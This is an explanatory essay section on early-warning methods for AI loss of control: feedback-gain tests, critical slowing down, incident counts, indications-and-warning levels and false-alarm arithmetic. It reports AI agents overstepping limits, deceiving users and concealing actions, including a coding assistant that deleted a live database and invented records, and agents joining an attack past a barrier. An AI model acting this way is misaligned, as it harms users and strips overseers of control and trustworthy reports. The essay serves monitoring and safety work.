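Operators can watch for signs that a system's feedback is getting stronger even when several growth curves fit its past data, as they do for METR's time horizon. Most of the indicators in the earlier cases suit only one kind of system. VPIN requires a record of trades, measures of lost variety require a model's output, and research-automation measures require a laboratory's internal records. The methods below apply more widely, but they help only if they leave people enough time to act and don't raise so many false alarms that people start ignoring them.

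### Adding noise to measure the gain

The most direct test for a loop is to change a system's output slightly at random and see whether the change affects its later outputs. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) developed this idea in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* for programs that make the same kind of prediction repeatedly. One of their examples is a search engine that predicts whether a page is news. If it features the pages it predicts are news, people click on them more, and the program uses those clicks as further evidence that they are news.

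Wager and colleagues test for feedback by adding a small random number to each prediction before the rest of the system uses it. The number is unrelated to anything else, so if it correlates with the next prediction, the system must have feedback. A correlation between today's predictions and tomorrow's isn't enough to show feedback, because they usually resemble each other even without it. Switching the predictor off would be a better test than checking that correlation, but other software may depend on the predictor.

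Suppose the operator adds 0.1 to a random half of the predictions and subtracts 0.1 from the rest. If the two halves then differ by 0.06 on average in the next period, a difference of 0.2 has come back as 0.06, and the gain is 0.3. The typical error of this estimate is

standard error = natural variation / (added noise × √n)

where n is the number of predictions, and the natural variation and the added noise are standard deviations. With a natural variation of 0.5 and added noise of 0.1, the error is about 0.16 for 1,000 predictions and 0.016 for 100,000. Reliably telling a gain of 0.99 from one of 1.01 would take more than half a million. A search engine makes that many predictions easily. A police force with a few hundred map squares doesn't, and neither does a laboratory that releases five models a year.

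Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that a search engine was using. Its operators were about to connect it more closely to other predictive systems and worried that this would create harmful loops. The test, which the researchers called a pilot study, was a simulation. They took about 100,000 data points from old logs, fitted the classifier on half of them and used about half a dozen rules to add artificial feedback to the other half. A typical rule raised one of the classifier's inputs in the next period if that input was already high and the predicted probability was above 50%.

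Over five simulated periods, the method recovered the rough shape of the planted feedback, even though the simulation's rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. The researchers had specified where to expect a sudden jump, which made the task easier. The method traced the feedback accurately in six further simulations, including one with no feedback. These results show that the calculation works, but not how well it would work on a live system, where the feedback has not been planted.

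The method would miss some loops. It compares each prediction with the next one and assumes that only the latest prediction matters, as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) states in its simpler explanation of the method. Detecting a loop that takes months to complete would require a much longer gap between measurements. The method also can't detect feedback that raises every prediction by the same amount. For a similar reason, it would miss a loop that runs through something all the items share, such as publishers' response to what a ranking rewards.

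An operator who knows the gain can subtract the feedback from later predictions, but Wager and colleagues point out that the noise also adds error. If the average squared prediction is 1, ignoring a gain of 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the squared error, while noise of 0.1 adds 0.01, so the correction would do more harm than the feedback. Ignoring a gain of 0.3 adds 0.09, so the correction is clearly worthwhile.

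### Slower recovery near a threshold

An operator who can't add noise may be able to learn from shocks that occur on their own, because the system recovers from them more slowly as the gain nears 1. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, reviewed evidence that this "critical slowing down" precedes abrupt changes in systems as different as lakes and climates. The idea is attractive because it doesn't require a detailed model of the system.

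Let x be how far a system is from its usual state. In each period, part of the old deviation remains and a new random shock arrives:

xₜ₊₁ = a · xₜ + noise

Here a is the gain. Multiplying a quantity by a multiplies its variance by a², and the variances of independent quantities add. Once the system has settled into a steady pattern, its variance V is therefore the same on both sides:

V = a² · V + s², so V = s² / (1 − a²)

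where s² is the variance of the shocks. With s² at 1, the variance is about 1.3 when a is 0.5, 5.3 when a is 0.9 and 50 when a is 0.99. The correlation between each value and the next also rises, since in this model it equals a.

It helps to watch both measures. If the variance of the shocks doubles, V also doubles even though the loop is no stronger, while the correlation stays the same. The correlation can mislead when the shocks themselves start to last longer, or when a system is about to swing back and forth, like the alternating crime forecast. At a = −0.9, the variance is again 5.3, but successive values have opposite signs, so an alarm set for rising correlation would not go off.

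The best evidence comes from ecology. In 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported gradually adding largemouth bass to a Wisconsin lake and comparing it with an untouched lake nearby. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing. The evidence from markets is weaker. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) looked for slowing down before major crashes in US and European stock indices and didn't find it, though prices did become more variable. There seems to be no published test on a deployed AI system.

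Slow recovery doesn't always precede a failure. A large enough push can tip a system that showed no sign of slowing, and a loop whose gain is above 1 from the start, like the booksellers', never approaches the threshold. Supporters of the method can reply that a system close to a threshold usually needs a smaller push to tip it, so slow recovery indicates how fragile the system is, even if it can't predict when the push will come.

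Short records are a bigger problem for AI. The standard error of an estimated correlation a is roughly √((1 − a²)/n) for n observations. With 50 observations, that is about 0.08 at a = 0.8 and 0.06 at a = 0.9, so the two values are hard to tell apart. With 500 observations, the errors fall to about 0.03 and 0.02, which is small enough to distinguish them. A market that produces a price every second supplies 500 observations in under ten minutes, but 500 rounds of retraining at the pace of the GPT-4o updates would take about a century.

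Developers could avoid this problem by studying many copies of a system at once instead of one copy for a long time. They could insert the same mild falsehood into thousands of test conversations and count how many turns the chatbot takes to stop repeating it. If each new version takes longer to recover, the loop within conversations is getting stronger. This method also avoids waiting for natural shocks, but it measures only the chatbot's side of the loop unless people take part.

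In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings questioned the common practice of testing indicators on records of systems known to have collapsed. They simulated systems that could tip over by chance, without approaching a threshold, and selected the ones that did. The usual indicators gave false positives in these records more often than they should, because a run of random pushes in one direction can tip a system and looks much like slow recovery on a chart.

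Their objection weakens the evidence from famous collapses more than it weakens the theory. Boettiger and Hastings found that fitting explicit models of the system reduced the bias, and they note that experiments with replicates avoid it entirely. Carpenter's experiment had the advantage of a lake chosen in advance, but it had only one treated lake. AI developers can avoid the bias more easily than ecologists because they can run the same model thousands of times, including runs in which nothing goes wrong.

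### Counting incidents and near misses

Incidents can be counted without a theory of the loop, but it can be hard to tell what the count measures. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for cases of AI systems working against their users' wishes or hiding what they were doing. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that contained suitable keywords and either an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420 possible reports. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each report from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

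Monthly incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. More posting doesn't fully explain the rise, because over the same period the number of possible reports grew only by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general grew by a factor of 1.3.

Scoring errors don't explain the rise either, unless they became more common. In the first month, incidents were about 0.2% of the 31,159 possible reports. Even if all of them were mistakes, the same error rate would have produced only about 112 false incidents among the 53,449 reports in the last month, leaving more than 200 unexplained.

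The total is less certain than the rise. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have left only 182. The researchers checked the scoring against two human experts on 52 posts, and Claude agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to detect an error that affects one post in 500, and errors that rare could still produce a large part of the count.

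A real rise in incidents also doesn't prove that a loop caused it, or even that AI systems are behaving worse. If people gave agents five times as much work, incidents would rise about fivefold even if the agents behaved the same way. Only the companies have the task counts needed to rule this out. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents or greater attention to good evidence could explain the increase.

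Their institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, now runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, which several outlets reported as a near doubling. If the total of 1,664 for 2026 runs to the end of July, January to May averaged 240 incidents a month. That would put July 28% above the January to May average, and much of the near doubling would be due to an unusually low count in June.

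Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory considers its figures an undercount, because an incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises it and posts about it on X. Most of this year's posts came from software developers, so a sudden problem among other users, such as nurses or benefit officers, could go unrecorded for some time.

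Counts based on the news have a different weakness, because a story about a rising count can raise another count. This creates a small reinforcing loop in the measurement. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor that gathers and labels news stories automatically. It filed the coverage of the Observatory's July figures as an incident under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), and had done the same with the March study in *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

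A catalogue of incidents can be useful even if it doesn't show a trend. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions, and grades how far each agent overstepped and how much it concealed. In 25 cases, the agent both overstepped and concealed. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine checks could have caught every case. But 21 of the 44 came from documents that Anthropic published about its own models, and METR chose another 18 from its tests because they seemed interesting. The company that discloses the most will look worst in such a list, and METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that nobody caught or reported.

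Near misses could give earlier warning because they are usually more common than accidents. After the July attack, OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had met the same barrier in its test environment and given up. A log of failed attempts, kept alongside the number of runs, might have shown that agents were trying harder to get past the barrier before any succeeded. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

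### Indications and warning

Counting incidents gives a deleted file the same weight as an attempt to evade shutdown. Intelligence agencies have long used a method, known as indications and warning, that gives more weight to particular kinds of evidence. During the Cold War, US analysts listed in advance what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving troops, and then watched for it. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted this method for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. They define loss of control as a state in which an AI system departs from its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

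They distinguish between an indicator, which is a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication, which is a documented case of it. They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Drift is the closest to a feedback loop, since it covers systems that lose their safety training through repeated deployment and user feedback and, at the extreme, systems that improve themselves.

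The distinction separates a plausible worry from evidence that it has come true. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have already appeared, but they don't assign any of their 11 examples to unauthorised acquisition of resources. By August, IST considered the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic clear cases of such acquisition.

The scheme sorts the evidence into levels, abridged here.

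| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
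| 5 | Control has failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The February report did not give a current level. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three recent sets of incidents at Level 2. Yet it found deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources in a single case, a combination listed under Level 4. In the February report's first example, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025 and invented records to hide it. That case also combined three indicators and did measurable harm.

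If Level 4 requires everything in its description, Level 2 is defensible, because such incidents aren't yet widespread. If one item is enough, the world reached Level 4 in 2025. The scheme doesn't specify which reading applies, give numbers for "isolated" or "widespread", or set a period after which old incidents stop counting. Two careful analysts could therefore assign very different levels to the same evidence. This is a serious fault in a system meant to trigger action, and it makes the list of behaviours more useful than the levels.

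The scheme also depends on events that somebody can document. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an accumulation of smaller harms that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse. The second kind may be hard to detect, because no single step need look like an incident. The experts who advised Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also expected loss of control to emerge gradually, which a scheme built around incidents is poorly suited to detect.

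Comparing the present with a fixed starting point, as well as with last month, can partly solve this. Suppose the share of an AI system's decisions that people check falls each month by 1% of its previous value. The share would drop by 45% in five years without triggering an alarm set for a 5% fall from the previous month, but an alarm set for a 5% fall from the start would go off in the sixth month. This works only for harms that someone measured at the start, and Kasirzadeh's concern is partly about how different harms combine.

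### Does the warning leave enough time?

A correct warning can still come too late. For exponential growth, the time left is the number of doublings before the limit multiplied by the doubling time:

time left = log₂(limit / present size) × doubling time

| Doubling time | Alarm at 1% of the limit | Alarm at 10% | Alarm at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 30 minutes |
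| 1 day | 6.6 days | 3.3 days | 1 day |
| 10 weeks | 66 weeks | 33 weeks | 10 weeks |

In this time, the operator has to collect the data, notice the change, decide what to do and do it. An alarm ten times as sensitive gives warning 3.3 doublings earlier, however fast the loop grows. If the loop doubles every ten weeks, that is more than seven months, so better detection is well worth building. If it doubles every half hour, that is less than two hours, and the operator may gain more from a response decided in advance, such as the Chicago exchange's automatic pause.

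Reporting delays alone can use up the time available to respond. The Observatory's July figures came out on 28 August, when the earliest incidents in them were eight weeks old. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report serious incidents. An activity that doubles daily grows fourfold in 2 days and almost 33,000-fold in 15. The researchers' own method could in principle produce a signal within minutes, but the signal is useful only if someone is ready to act on it.

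In the July incident, the agents' messages could have given about two days' notice before most of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible. An alarm on the messages would probably have made that delay much shorter, since it would have identified the agents directly. But it would have helped only if somebody had the authority to stop the runs within those two days.

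The formula overestimates the time left when growth is speeding up. Starting at 1% of the limit, with a first doubling time of three days, it gives about 20 days. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, fewer than 12 days remain. An operator who has seen the doubling time shrink should plan for less time than the latest doubling time implies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that at the highest levels of their scheme, there may be too little time between detection and intervention to contain the system.

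### Why most alarms about rare events are false

An alarm can be right most of the time about each case and still be wrong nearly every time it goes off. Let p be the share of periods in which the event really is approaching, s the share of those in which the alarm goes off, and f the share of ordinary periods in which it goes off by mistake. Then

share of alarms that are false = f · (1 − p) / (f · (1 − p) + s · p)

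The table assumes that the alarm catches 90% of real events.

| How often the event is approaching | False alarms, if f is 5% | False alarms, if f is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period in 10 | 33% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 98% |

VPIN and the search for incidents on X both have this problem. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the posts that passed the search's first filter later scored at least 5. The researchers designed that filter to let through anything doubtful because a slower, more careful model would read the results. Two stages work well when the second check is much more accurate and there is still time to run it.

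Requiring two indicators to go off together also helps, if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two alarms each catch 90% of events, go off by mistake in 5% of ordinary periods and err independently. If an event is approaching in 1 period in 1,000, requiring both alarms lowers the share of alarms that are false from 98% to 76%, but it also lowers the share of events caught to 81%. The gain disappears if both depend on the same flawed number, as VPIN and an alarm for high trading volume would.

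The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. In the table's 1-in-1,000 row, with f at 5%, there are about 55 false alarms for every real one. Stopping trades for five seconds does so little harm that it is worth doing 56 times to prevent one crash. Stopping the training of a large model for months is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is more than 56 times as great as the harm from the delay. A company could instead pause training for a few hours after an alarm to check whether it was right.
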